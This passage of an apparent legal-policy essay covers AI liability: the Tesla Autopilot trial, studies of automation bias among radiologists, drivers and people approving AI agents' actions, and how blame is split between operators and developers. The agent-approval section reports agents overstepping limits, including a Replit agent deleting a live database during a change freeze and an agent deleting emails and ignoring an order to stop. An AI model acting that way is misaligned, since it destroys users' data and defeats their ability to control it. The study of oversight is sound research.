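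The plaintiffs answer the argument about braking by pointing to what drivers expected. Florida's consumer-expectations test does not require proof that another car would have stopped. In 2016 Musk said that Tesla's radar would detect a dense object in the road and brake even if it were "an alien spaceship", and Tesla claimed in a video that year that the person in the driver's seat was only there for legal reasons. A buyer who believed these claims might well expect the car to stop for a parked Tahoe.

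This argument has a weakness, because nobody showed that McGee had seen the video, and he did not think Musk's statements had influenced his purchase. But he had probably watched other videos about the car, including one of people driving with their hands off the wheel. Also, the expectations test depends on what ordinary consumers expect, so the plaintiffs needed McGee's own beliefs mainly to show that better warnings would have changed what he did.

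Schreiber told Jalopnik that Tesla's post-trial motion merely reargued points that Bloom had decided before the trial. An appeals court can still disagree with her on questions of law, though it will usually defer to a jury on disputed facts. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes the basic issue, how far a company must go to make its product foolproof, as an old one in product liability. McGee's 23 logged lockouts make the question narrower here, because they gave Tesla a record of an actual careless driver.

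Other juries have had little chance to consider the question since, because Tesla has continued to settle. One of those settlements ended a California suit over a 2023 crash that killed the driver of a Model S when it hit a parked fire truck. According to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Its Autopilot Fire Truck Case* (2026), Tesla settled just before a jury could hear the case.

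## Can people supervise AI reliably, and how much does training help?

George McGee, the driver in *Benavides*, had to watch the road while Autopilot steered. Radiologists who check a diagnostic model and people who approve an AI agent's actions have similar jobs. Experiments and road studies show that people in these roles often check too little and miss errors they could have caught. General lessons about AI's limits have done little to change this. Quick feedback, skill at the underlying task and the chance to judge before seeing the AI's answer seem to help more.

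### Why attention fails

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error that result from it. A radiologist makes an error of commission if she sees a suspicious shadow but calls the scan clear because the model did. She makes an error of omission if she never examines that part of the scan because the model raised no alert.

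In 2010 the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they explained the bias as a problem of attention. People have limited attention and give less of it to a source that usually seems right, especially when they have other work to do. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues interviewed twelve regular AI users for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), and one said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

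Rare errors are also harder to notice. If a model wrongly clears one scan in a thousand, a radiologist who reads forty scans a day would meet such an error about once every five working weeks. People who passively watch for rare events get worse at spotting them over time, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, the lawyer Nanda Min Htin gives the example of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, which crashed in 2021. The device controlling engine power malfunctioned, and the pilots did not check their engine instruments for several minutes. When the autopilot disengaged, they could not recover.

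Those pilots had also lost situational awareness, the knowledge of what a machine is doing and will do next. For drivers, part of the loss is physical. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* explains that a driver's gaze normally guides the hands, and that automatic steering breaks this link. In an earlier experiment, drivers using automatic steering looked further ahead than usual, but after taking over they swerved more and came closer to a collision.

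Automation also erodes skills, though more slowly, by taking away the routine work that keeps people in practice. AInauten's *Over-reliance on chatbots can diminish critical-thinking skills, study finds* summarises a four-week MIT study of 67 people who judged whether news headlines and images were genuine. They were 21 percent more likely to be right with an AI assistant, but by the fourth week their unaided performance on new images had fallen by 15.3 percent. Some of that fall may have been tiredness, since *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) reports that unaided accuracy fell about twice as fast when people were tested straight after using the AI as when they were tested before it.

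### The fire experiment

Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment on whether people would trust a machine they had just seen fail. An "Emergency Guide Robot" led 42 volunteers, mostly students, to a conference room to fill in a survey. With some, the robot first entered the wrong room and drove in circles. With others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter said it had broken down.

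The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot pointed them to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway they had come in by. In the main test everyone followed it, however badly it had performed earlier. People began to doubt the robot only in later variations, when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency. Even then, some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Htin conflates the main test with these variations in writing that every participant headed for a blocked exit.

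The experiment is weaker evidence about trained supervisors than its fame suggests. Nobody had asked the volunteers to supervise the robot or taught them how it might fail, and the exit it showed them in the main test was real. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* adds that they may have sensed no danger, or may have followed the robot to be polite or to finish the study.

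### Doctors

An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues is a much closer match to the radiologist in the hospital example. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it the clearest estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, each time after seeing a rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings they saw were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

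| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop is enormous, but the researchers wrote the suggestions themselves and made 30 percent of the later ones wrong. A real product's errors may be easier or harder to spot.

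Doctors resist bad advice better when they have already reached their own answer. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of radiography, participants interpreted each image before they saw the AI's feedback. Correct feedback then raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8, or by 9.6 among students. Incorrect feedback did far less damage than in the mammogram study, though the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison.

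In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) also had doctors answer first. They gave 46 dermatology doctors 16 questions each, then showed them an AI system's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Of the 736 answers, 110 changed from wrong to right after the doctors saw the advice, 23 changed from right to wrong, and the rest stayed right or stayed wrong.

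The sources mattered a great deal when the AI was wrong. Doctors who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the cited sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the grouping depends on the doctors' own impressions. Still, a doctor who checks the citations, as a careful user should, can be misled by them.

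Specialists using a real tool have done better. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists examined tissue with and without AI. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 AI-assisted observations, and a pathologist adopted its error and did worse as a result in only 12 of those. The pathologists did not necessarily catch the other 108 errors, since they might have got some of those observations wrong without AI. Still, the result suggests that experts do not simply accept whatever a machine tells them.

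Adding a doctor does not guarantee a safer result either. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two randomised trials, published in 2025 and 2026, in which doctors working with a language model did not reliably outperform the model alone.

### Drivers

The road studies measured attention rather than missed hazards, so they give no error rates comparable to the doctors'. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, describes two month-long studies. According to the trade publication Electronics360, one study lent 29 volunteers a Volvo with Pilot Assist, which helps with steering and speed. They were much more likely to eat or check their phones with the system on than when driving unaided, and some did so more as the weeks passed. The trade site EVMagz reports that they were distracted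 over 30 percent of the time.

The other study gave a 2020 Tesla Model 3 to 14 people who had never used partial automation. Over about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, they triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. Malay Mail (2024) reports that they responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the steering wheel. In a text republished by the Colorado Department of Transportation, the institute's president, David Harkey, said that people trained to think paying attention means nudging the wheel will do exactly that.

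The warnings taught these drivers how to satisfy a sensor. McGee's car used the same kind of sensor, which did not detect that he had looked away. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes would come closer to measuring attention. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, the report on the Volvo trial, argues for better monitoring partly because one group was highly distracted from the start, before they had time to become complacent.

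Steering design may also matter. Some systems stay on when the driver makes small steering corrections. In a survey in IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, owners of cars with such systems were 40 to 48 percent less likely than others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. The survey recorded only what owners said they would do, and people who choose these cars may differ in other ways.

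### Approving an agent's actions

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how well 113 people who did not work in software could control an AI agent. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

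People who had to approve every action blocked about 60 percent of the excessive ones and took an average of eight seconds per decision. Another group first set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This group blocked only about 40 percent. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them, and they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they saw. All the groups reported feeling in control. The comparison is weakened because Yan added people to the rule-setting group after random assignment had ended.

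Some of those approvals were probably not mistakes. Nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, though nobody had asked it to. Excluding that action, the people who reviewed each action individually blocked about 68 percent. But a fifth of these people also let the assistant announce publicly that the user was travelling.

Programmers have the skill to check an agent's work in detail, but they miss defects too. Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 programmers six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect but passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned everyone that these checks covered only basic functions. In the first round, the programmers found and fixed the defect in 10 of 36 cases, or 28 percent. In 79 percent of the cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence at four or five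 out of five. They spent almost eleven minutes on the tasks where they found the defect and less than six where they did not.

A clearer display of the agent's work does not necessarily fix this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The twelve participants found errors faster with it, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they felt surer that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often pointed to the "reasonable" process behind it. Similarly, experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026).

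Sometimes the user gets no real chance to intervene. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) notes that an agent may return control only after it has acted, or keep going when the user tries to stop it. It cites an agent from the software company Replit that deleted a founder's live database during an explicit freeze on changes. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting her emails anyway and ignored her order to stop.

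### Training people about AI

Much AI training consists of general lessons on how the technology works and why it makes mistakes. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a short version. They randomly chose which final-year school pupils would read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and its proper use. The pupils then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong, and adopted the wrong ones 52.1 percent of the time. Reading the text did not significantly reduce that figure. According to a summary by the University of Warwick, the text made pupils reject more of the correct advice.

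A longer lesson, a two-hour workshop, had somewhat better results in a trial with 116 middle-school pupils (*Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, 2026). Those who attended asked more follow-up questions and judged the answers to vague prompts more carefully. Their scores on science problems were modestly higher but still low, and the paper contains no claim that the effect lasts.

Twenty hours of AI training did not protect doctors from bad AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could use or ignore ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70 percent consulted the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the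 researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored 73.3 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the doctors given error-free suggestions. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points.

The score covered all six cases, so the effect on the three with planted errors was probably larger. The trial is good evidence that trained people still make these errors. But every doctor in it had taken the course, so it cannot show that training is useless or how much worse the doctors would have done without it.

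Warning people that a tool is unreliable has worked similarly poorly. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after the researchers told them the system was unreliable. Dissanayake's programmers missed most of the defects despite a warning about the automatic checks.

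Financial incentives help people supervise AI a little. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports an experiment with a model that was usually wrong on the questions asked. People answered 27 percent of the questions correctly on their own and 9 percent with the AI. Paying them for accuracy raised their score with the AI only to 16 percent. Liability is also a financial incentive, and a much larger one than an experimenter can offer, but people face it years after the error and only in the few cases that cause an injury.

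Training may work better when it tells people where a particular system goes wrong. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people which questions they would trust a language model with, before and after teaching them the model's known strengths and weaknesses. Eighteen of the 20 got better at predicting the model's errors, and the effect was large (0.88 standard deviations).

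The study had no untrained comparison group, reused the same questions and tested people in the same session. Some participants also applied the lessons to questions where they did not hold. On questions about moral scenarios, their success at predicting the model's errors fell from 64 to 12 percent. An earlier study with similar teaching found no improvement in the answers people gave with the model's help, perhaps because people can know that a model is wrong without knowing the right answer. A radiologist is better placed because, if she learns that a model misses small tumours near the diaphragm, she can look there herself.

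**Feedback.** People can also learn a system's weaknesses by finding out promptly when it has misled them. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants discuss reasoning questions with an AI assistant that argued for the wrong answer in four conversations, then measured whether it could persuade them in a fifth. The assistant persuaded people 21 percent of the time when they had seen the correct answer after each conversation, and 48 percent when they had not. The pattern held in a further experiment that randomly assigned people to get feedback or not.

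Dissanayake's programmers also improved, catching 51 percent of the hidden defects after they saw the results of their first three tasks, up from 28 percent before. Everyone got this feedback, so practice may explain part of the gain. A visible failure seems to have a much shorter effect. The programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second sample is tiny, and overall the programmers did no better after a visible failure than before one, but the drop suggests that the effect of an alarming example in a training course may wear off quickly.

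People rarely get this kind of feedback at work. In the hospital example, the patient learned of the missed tumour after fourteen months. A hospital could give feedback sooner by mixing scans with known results into the radiologist's daily work and telling her at once what she missed. Htin would go further and require hospitals to drill their staff on the AI's failures.

In three studies, people with more skill at the job itself supervised AI more reliably. In the coding study, beginners caught 17 percent of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced ones 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that when an AI label about tutoring was wrong, experienced tutors went wrong in 66 percent of cases and lay people in 75.5 percent. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*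 found a far stronger effect in a simulation with 20 radiology residents. The odds of automation bias among the more senior residents were about a tenth of those among the junior ones, though the sample was small and the cases were written descriptions.

This complicates the case for laws that require training in the use of AI. The evidence suggests that people supervise AI better when they could do the task without it, and a course on the tool cannot replace years of reading scans. If regular use of AI also erodes those skills, a hospital may need to schedule practice without it.

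### Changing the task

People are less likely to over-rely on an AI if they are asked to commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's answer, according to research summarised in *Verification Learning Theory* (2026). This takes extra time, which offsets some of the savings that made the AI attractive. A hospital can enforce the practice with software that hides the AI's marks on a scan until the radiologist has recorded her own reading. If the hospital only instructs her to "read independently", she has to remember to do so even after dozens of scans.

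Forced delays have weaker support. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) made people wait 15 seconds before a final decision, but it also explained the AI's advice during the wait, so the effect of the delay can't be separated from that of the explanation. Explanations can fail or backfire. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment in which visual explanations did not prevent a biased model from lowering clinicians' accuracy. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that explanations raise trust in both right and wrong suggestions, and that showing sources or admitting uncertainty does more to help people tell them apart, though Chanda's results with dermatologists give reason for caution about sources.

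### What a court can expect of a trained user

A court can expect a radiologist to look at every scan, and to look most carefully where she knows the model is weak. It can expect more if the hospital lets her record her own reading before she sees the model's, gives her time to do so, and tells her about past misses. It should not assume that she will read a scan as well after the model has wrongly called it clear as she would have without seeing that result.

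That assumption can change the result under the Hand formula. Suppose the model wrongly clears 100 scans a year with a visible tumour, and each missed tumour costs $100,000. If radiologists catch 80 of them, the remaining harm is $2 million, and a developer could reasonably decline to spend $3 million on a complete fix. If they catch only 46, roughly the rate of the most experienced readers in the mammogram experiment, the remaining harm is $5.4 million and the developer must pay for the fix. Radiologists using a real tool may do much better, as the pathologists seem to have done. A developer that relies on users to catch errors should therefore have to measure how many they catch.

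Drivers control some of their inattention. A court can fairly blame a driver who reaches for a phone or watches a film, whether or not that driver was trained. It has less reason to expect a driver who has not steered for half an hour to take over within a second or two as smoothly as someone who was already driving. The momentary lapses that worry Selbst fall between these cases. In judging them, a court should consider whether the car monitored the driver's eyes or only the pressure on the wheel.

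For agents, the standard should depend on what the user could see. Someone who approves a clearly worded request to post private plans in public has little excuse. A professional programmer should test important code rather than rely on a passing check, particularly after a warning. But even the advanced programmers missed about four in ten hidden defects. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software workers, found that how closely they watch an agent varies with the apparent risk, their trust in the agent, the time they have and how tired they are. An employer that requires workers to approve hundreds of actions a day should expect them to become careless. If an agent acts before asking, or continues after the user tells it to stop, better user training would not have prevented the harm.

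## Does blame fall on the nearest human more than their control warrants?

When an automated system fails, observers often blame the person who was supposed to catch the failure, even if that person had little chance of doing so. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In her version, the human operator takes the impact and the technology comes away undamaged. The idea combines three claims:

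- The operator gets more blame than their control over the outcome justifies.
- The technology keeps its reputation because the operator takes the blame.
- Nobody has to intend this result.

Two claims need separate evidence: that the nearest human gets more blame than their control warrants, and that blaming them protects the manufacturer. Blaming a pilot may help an aircraft maker's reputation, for example, even if the pilot deserved all of the blame.

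### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

At 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, two workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania were trying to clear a clogged pipe when they accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed. But a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out, and the backup supply failed because someone had left its valves closed after a test two days earlier. No indicator in the control room showed how much water was left, so the operators had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and turned off the remaining pumps. Over a third of the core melted.

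Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error. A presidential commission described wider problems at the plant but still wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor "except for human failures". Elish points to the misleading instruments and the managers, who had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the clogged pipe.

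Air France Flight 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris in 2009 when ice blocked its airspeed sensors. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computer stopped preventing manoeuvres that could stall the plane. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. Once the nose was too high, the computer rejected the sensor readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the warning came back. The plane hit the Atlantic less than five minutes after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

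French investigators listed the plane's warnings, the crew's training, and the crew's responses among the causes. American news reports focused on the pilots. A CNN story mentioned only in its second half that Airbus knew these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them.

These cases are good evidence about the press but weaker evidence of excessive blame, because the operators made serious mistakes in both. Elish accepts that the control-room staff made the accident worse and that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover. She also chose two famous accidents, which can't show how common the pattern is.

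The rules for certifying autopilots are her best evidence that nobody has to intend the result. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, under those rules only the pilot can have failed.

Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the mid-1980s. When technicians typed commands quickly, the machine could deliver a dose while indicating that it had not, so they gave another. The *New York Times* blamed a "Computer Mistake" in a headline, and patients and families sued the manufacturer. Elish suggests that the technicians escaped blame because they had no way to see the fault and because investigators had traced it before the accidents became widely known. If she is right, operators are most likely to be blamed when an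 accident becomes news immediately and they had some sign that something was wrong.

### Moral blame, criminal guilt and the duty to pay

Elish writes about public blame rather than legal liability, though she expects public blame to influence the law through news coverage and accident reports. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) separate the two more carefully. Someone deserves moral blame only if they could have acted differently, could have foreseen the result, and fell short of the care they owed others. A criminal conviction usually requires a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind, such as recklessness. Liability for negligence requires the elements described at the start, beginning with a duty of care.

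Criminal liability, fault and damages can fall on different parties. Only the safety driver was convicted after the fatal Uber crash. In the *Benavides* case, the jury assigned most of the fault to the driver, but Tesla owed more money.

In *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) use a related term. A liability sink is a person who absorbs legal liability for a system they barely control, as a heat sink draws unwanted heat away from a machine. They argue that English law makes the doctor the easiest target, because a claim against the doctor needs less evidence than proving a defect in the model and the doctor's employer can afford to pay.

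If the radiologist in the hospital example were an employee, she might therefore pay nothing herself, but the court would have to find her negligent before it could hold the hospital liable for her mistake. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* points out that a lawsuit harms a clinician professionally and personally no matter who pays. Lawton and colleagues add that doctors involved in such incidents can suffer depression and anxiety, and may find it harder to learn from a mistake when nobody can explain the AI's part in it.

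### Where the AI's share of blame goes

Many people blame an AI system itself, but no court can make it pay. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested where that blame goes when people have to assign it to someone else. They recruited 199 American adults online, taught them a simplified version of negligence law, and gave each of them two of four invented cases. The victim lost $100,000 in each:

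- A fan cloned an influencer's voice with several tools, one of them an AI system, and posted recordings of her pretending to be a kidnap victim. A scammer played one to her husband, who paid a ransom.
- A man gave his friend a diet plan written by an AI system and added his own advice to fast. The friend had a kidney condition, ignored the AI's warning to see a doctor, and ended up in hospital.
- An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, and the company trained the system on it. Other users extracted long passages and posted them online, and the author lost his book deal.
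- A restaurant owner asked an AI system to fix his slow website. It deleted a neighbour's business records from the server they shared.

The mock jurors divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and its "deployer". In these cases the deployer is the company that both developed the system and offered it to the public, so it combines two roles that are separate in the hospital example.

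In the first phase, 69 of the 190 people in this analysis (36 percent) gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. About three-quarters of these judgments concerned the novel or the deleted records, the two cases in which the company had helped cause the harm. Blaming the AI can also protect the company that made it, as when one juror gave the AI 65 percent of the fault for deleting the records without checking and gave the company none because it "wasn't directly involved".

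In the second phase, the researchers explained that an AI system is not a legal person and asked everyone to divide the fault again without it. Three people had given identical answers about the novel, and each moved the AI's 15 percent differently:

| Percent of fault | Author (victim) | Company | Editor (user) | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, first phase | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Juror A, second phase | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
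| Juror B, second phase | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Juror C, second phase | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

Juror A gave the AI's whole share to the company. Juror B scaled up everyone's share in proportion, so the author's 10 out of the remaining 85 became 12 percent. Juror C raised the author's and editor's shares by much more than Juror B did and lowered the company's, although the company had done nothing different.

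Nguyen and colleagues say that blame "leaks" when it goes to the victim or user, and measure this in two ways. For the broader measure, they assume that the company should take the AI's whole share, so both Juror B and Juror C leaked blame. By this measure, blame leaked in 71 of 97 judgments (73 percent). It went to the user alone in 31, the victim alone in 23, and both in 17. The stricter measure allows for proportional scaling and counts only Juror C, which puts leakage at 26 of 95 judgments (27 percent).

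The stricter figure is better evidence of bias, because American courts commonly scale shares in proportion when one party can't pay, and the researchers don't fully endorse the view that the company should absorb everything. Even 27 percent may be too high, because some people may have changed their minds, and nobody repeated the task with the AI still included to check. The participants all had university degrees and did not deliberate with other jurors. The users in these cases had chosen to use a tool, whereas a safety driver or a radiologist is employed to supervise one.

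The leak can cost the victim a lot. If each defendant owes only its own share and the editor has no money, the author would collect $55,000 from the company under Juror A's division but only $30,000 under Juror C's.

In the last phase, the researchers taught people how the percentages of fault they assigned would determine payments, and a calculator showed the payments as they typed. Some learned a rule with a sharp threshold, such as one that gives nothing to a victim who bears half the fault. Only 10 of 258 judgments moved across the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among people who had not learned that rule. One juror lowered the victim's fault from 50 percent to 49, just enough to allow compensation, and gave the same reasons as before. But most people did not adjust the fault to produce a particular payment, and the researchers use this result to support a change in the liability rules.

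### When driver and car both make a mistake

In five studies, Awad and Levine (2020) asked people about imaginary crashes that killed a pedestrian. Most of the cars had a main driver and a standby driver who was supposed to correct the main driver's mistakes. Either driver could be a human or a machine. In some crashes, only one driver made a mistake, by swerving into a pedestrian the car would otherwise have missed. In others, both made mistakes: the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the standby driver failed to step in.

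When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver, and the amount of blame did not reliably differ between humans and machines. When both drivers made mistakes, people blamed the human more. The gap was about 17 points on a scale of 0 to 100 in each of the first two studies. It was nearly 11 points when people read realistic newspaper articles about the crash, but only 2.6 points when a representative sample of 2,000 Americans read similar articles.

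That last result is the best guide to how a jury would decide, and it shows only a small gap. The representative sample gave humans about 69 points and machines about 67. People rated each driver separately, but if a jury converted those ratings into shares of fault, the human would get about 51 percent and the machine 49. This gap alone would make little difference to what a carmaker pays, although Awad and Levine fear that juries will put too little pressure on carmakers.

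In the first study, people gave the machine 68 points of blame when both drivers were machines, but only 57 when the same machine drove in the same way with a human on standby. The human's presence reduced the blame on the technology, as Elish would predict. This may not show misplaced blame, though, because the industry was responsible for both mistakes in the all-machine car.

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, studied crashes in which the automation failed and the driver had no reasonable chance to prevent the accident. People still gave the driver most of the blame, according to IO+'s *Drivers of automated vehicles are blamed for crashes they cannot reasonably avoid*. Because the drivers had so little control, this directly supports the claim that blame exceeds control.

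### Doctors who disagree with an AI

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who missed an abnormality to be more culpable if an AI had found it. According to Penn State, mock jurors were less likely to hold the radiologist liable when the AI had missed it too. The radiologist in the hospital example agreed with a model that wrongly marked the scan as clear, so these jurors would probably have treated her more leniently than a colleague who had overruled a correct warning.

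That isn't necessarily unfair. A correct warning makes a tumour easier to find, so a radiologist who ignores it had a better chance to prevent the harm. But jurors already know the outcome. Suppose a model flags 100 scans and only 10 of them show a real tumour. A radiologist who dismisses 90 of the warnings, 89 of them correctly, has done well, but the jury hears only about the one she got wrong. Telling jurors the AI's error rate reduced the liability they saw, so this kind of information seems to reduce the extra blame radiologists receive.

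Hindsight distorts malpractice cases against radiologists even when no AI is involved. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone points out an abnormality, jurors can see it and find it hard to excuse a trained doctor for missing it. Hindsight may therefore account for some of the blame that radiologists get after an AI error.

The same team later tested whether the radiologist's working method affected jurors' judgments. Nearly 75 percent of mock jurors found that a radiologist who reviewed the scan once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53 percent when the radiologist reviewed it twice, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. The error and the injury were the same in both cases, so jurors were responding to the care the doctor took. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a second look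 would help when the AI also misses the abnormality.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, found that agreeing with an AI protects doctors even when the treatment is unusual. Their participants read about a cancer patient who suffered harm after receiving either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a nonstandard one. They rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7. The 1,202 American adults in the study gave these average ratings:

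| Dose the doctor gave | AI recommended that dose | AI recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Agreeing with the AI raised the doctor's rating by about 0.4 points, whichever dose the doctor chose. A sample of 248 German doctors also thought it more reasonable to accept an AI's standard advice than to reject it.

These results complicate the idea of a moral crumple zone. People did not automatically blame the nearest human, and they judged a doctor less harshly for following the machine's recommendation. That gives doctors a reason to defer to the machine. Grayson Baird, one of the radiology researchers, told Radiology Business that for radiologists "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". The studies covered only judgments of the doctor, so they can't show whether the blame a doctor avoids moves to the developer or disappears.

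### When people blame the machine or the company more

Some research contradicts Elish's account more directly. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, who found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation they tested. This finding is compatible with Awad and Levine's results if people generally judge machines harshly, but less so when a human was there to catch the mistake.

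Jurors also judge companies more harshly than the crumple zone idea would suggest. In *Business on Trial* (2000), Valerie Hans found that the jurors she studied held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals, but found little support for the theory that jurors make companies pay because the companies are rich. The same jurors were also suspicious of injured people who sued.

Lima and colleagues found in 2023 that people held both developers and users responsible when machines caused harm, but expected developers to pay more. A user could therefore receive much of the moral blame without becoming a liability sink.

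### How to tell unfair blame from deserved blame

An operator may get most of the blame because they were most at fault. Showing that the blame was unfair requires comparing it with what the operator and everyone else could have done.

Porter and colleagues offer tests of whether the operator could practically have acted differently, understood enough about the situation, and had a role that a person could perform with the support available. A driver's duty to take over instantly fails the last test, and so does a radiologist's duty to check more scans than she has time for.

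A court could answer some of these questions with an experiment. Suppose 100 radiologists of similar experience read the patient's first scan, mixed in with forty others, after the model has wrongly marked it as clear. If 85 of them find the tumour, the radiologist who missed it did worse than her peers, and blaming her seems fair. If only 20 find it, her mistake was due more to the working conditions than to her. A similar experiment in a flight simulator could show how many crews would have saved Flight 447 given the same confusing stall warning.

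A second comparison would show whether the machine's involvement had changed the blame. One group of mock jurors could read the hospital case as it happened, and another could read a version in which a junior doctor, instead of an AI model, wrongly marked the scan as clear. Suppose jurors assigned the radiologist 50 percent of the fault in the junior doctor's version and 70 percent in the AI version. The extra 20 points might be justified if she knew the model was unreliable and so had more reason to check it. But if she knew equally little about both, the difference would suggest that jurors had blamed her for part of the machine's error.

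An operator who was plainly careless can still get too much of the blame. Porter and colleagues accept that the Uber safety driver had been negligent, but they object that she alone bore criminal liability. The overall result could be unfair even if her conviction was justified. Whether it was unfair depends on what the company did, which may get little attention in a trial of the driver alone.

The radiologist would have trouble proving any of this. She would need the hospital's workload records and the developer's data on how often other doctors missed the same kind of tumour. Both organisations would probably owe more if her share of the fault fell.

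## When does a duty on users weaken a developer's incentive to make AI safer?

Economists who study accident law focus more on how a legal rule changes what people do before an accident than on who deserves the blame afterward. They usually look for the rule that minimizes the sum of the harm from accidents and the money and effort spent preventing them. A duty on users can lower that total, but it can also raise it if users' care prevents little harm and the duty excuses the developer from a cheap repair.

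### Accidents that two parties can prevent

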